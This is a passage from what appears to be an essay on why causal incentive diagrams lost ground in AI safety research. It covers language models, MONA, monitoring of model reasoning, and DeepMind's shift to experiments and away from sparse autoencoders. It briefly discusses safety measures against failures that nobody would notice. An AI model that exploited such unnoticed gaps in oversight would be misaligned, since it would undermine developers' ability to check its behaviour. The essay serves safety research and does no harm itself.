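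But missing data cannot explain why so few people kept drawing and comparing proposals. The 2019 researchers drew their diagrams from descriptions of proposed systems, without collecting data about users or measuring effects. Anyone could have done the same for the methods in DeepMind's 2025 plan, at least as a first step. Any explanation of why this didn't become common practice has to consider what researchers would have gained from it.

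### Language models and cheaper tests

The rise of language models changed which proposals mattered. The 2019 diagrams mostly describe agents with a stated reward function. A diagram of a language model has to assume a utility, and that assumption may be what people disagree about. Several of the newer proposals, such as removing harmful material from the training data or monitoring a model's reasoning, also depend on details that a small diagram would leave out.

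The diagrams could still be used for language models. MONA's experiments included language models, and its safety argument used the 2021 incentive criterion. The 2026 theorem about honest answers applies to any system that developers train only by judging its behavior. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, which makes questions about reward relevant again. The shift to language models made the old diagrams less useful, but it doesn't fully explain why researchers didn't draw new ones.

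The availability of experiments seems a stronger reason why causal diagrams lost ground. Once language models could debate, write code and operate computers, researchers could try out a proposal and measure where it failed. DeepMind held other research to the same standard. Its interpretability team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding meaningful patterns inside a model. Shah and Farquhar report that the team moved most of its effort elsewhere after getting mainly negative results on practical tasks. It now measures its progress on tasks chosen to stand in for real problems.

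These explanations can all be true, and they apply to different uses of the diagrams. Lack of causal knowledge mainly prevents engineers from applying a diagram to a working product. Language models made the 2019 diagrams less relevant, and experiments gave researchers another way to choose between proposals. No one has tested how much each reason mattered, and most people who chose other methods have not said whether they considered diagrams.

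Experiments work best for failures that researchers can recognize, which limits how much weight this history should carry. The 2025 plan concedes that some safety measures are most valuable when nobody would notice the failure. An argument from the structure of training could help in those cases, but a developer would first have to persuade an assessor that the diagram contains every important arrow.
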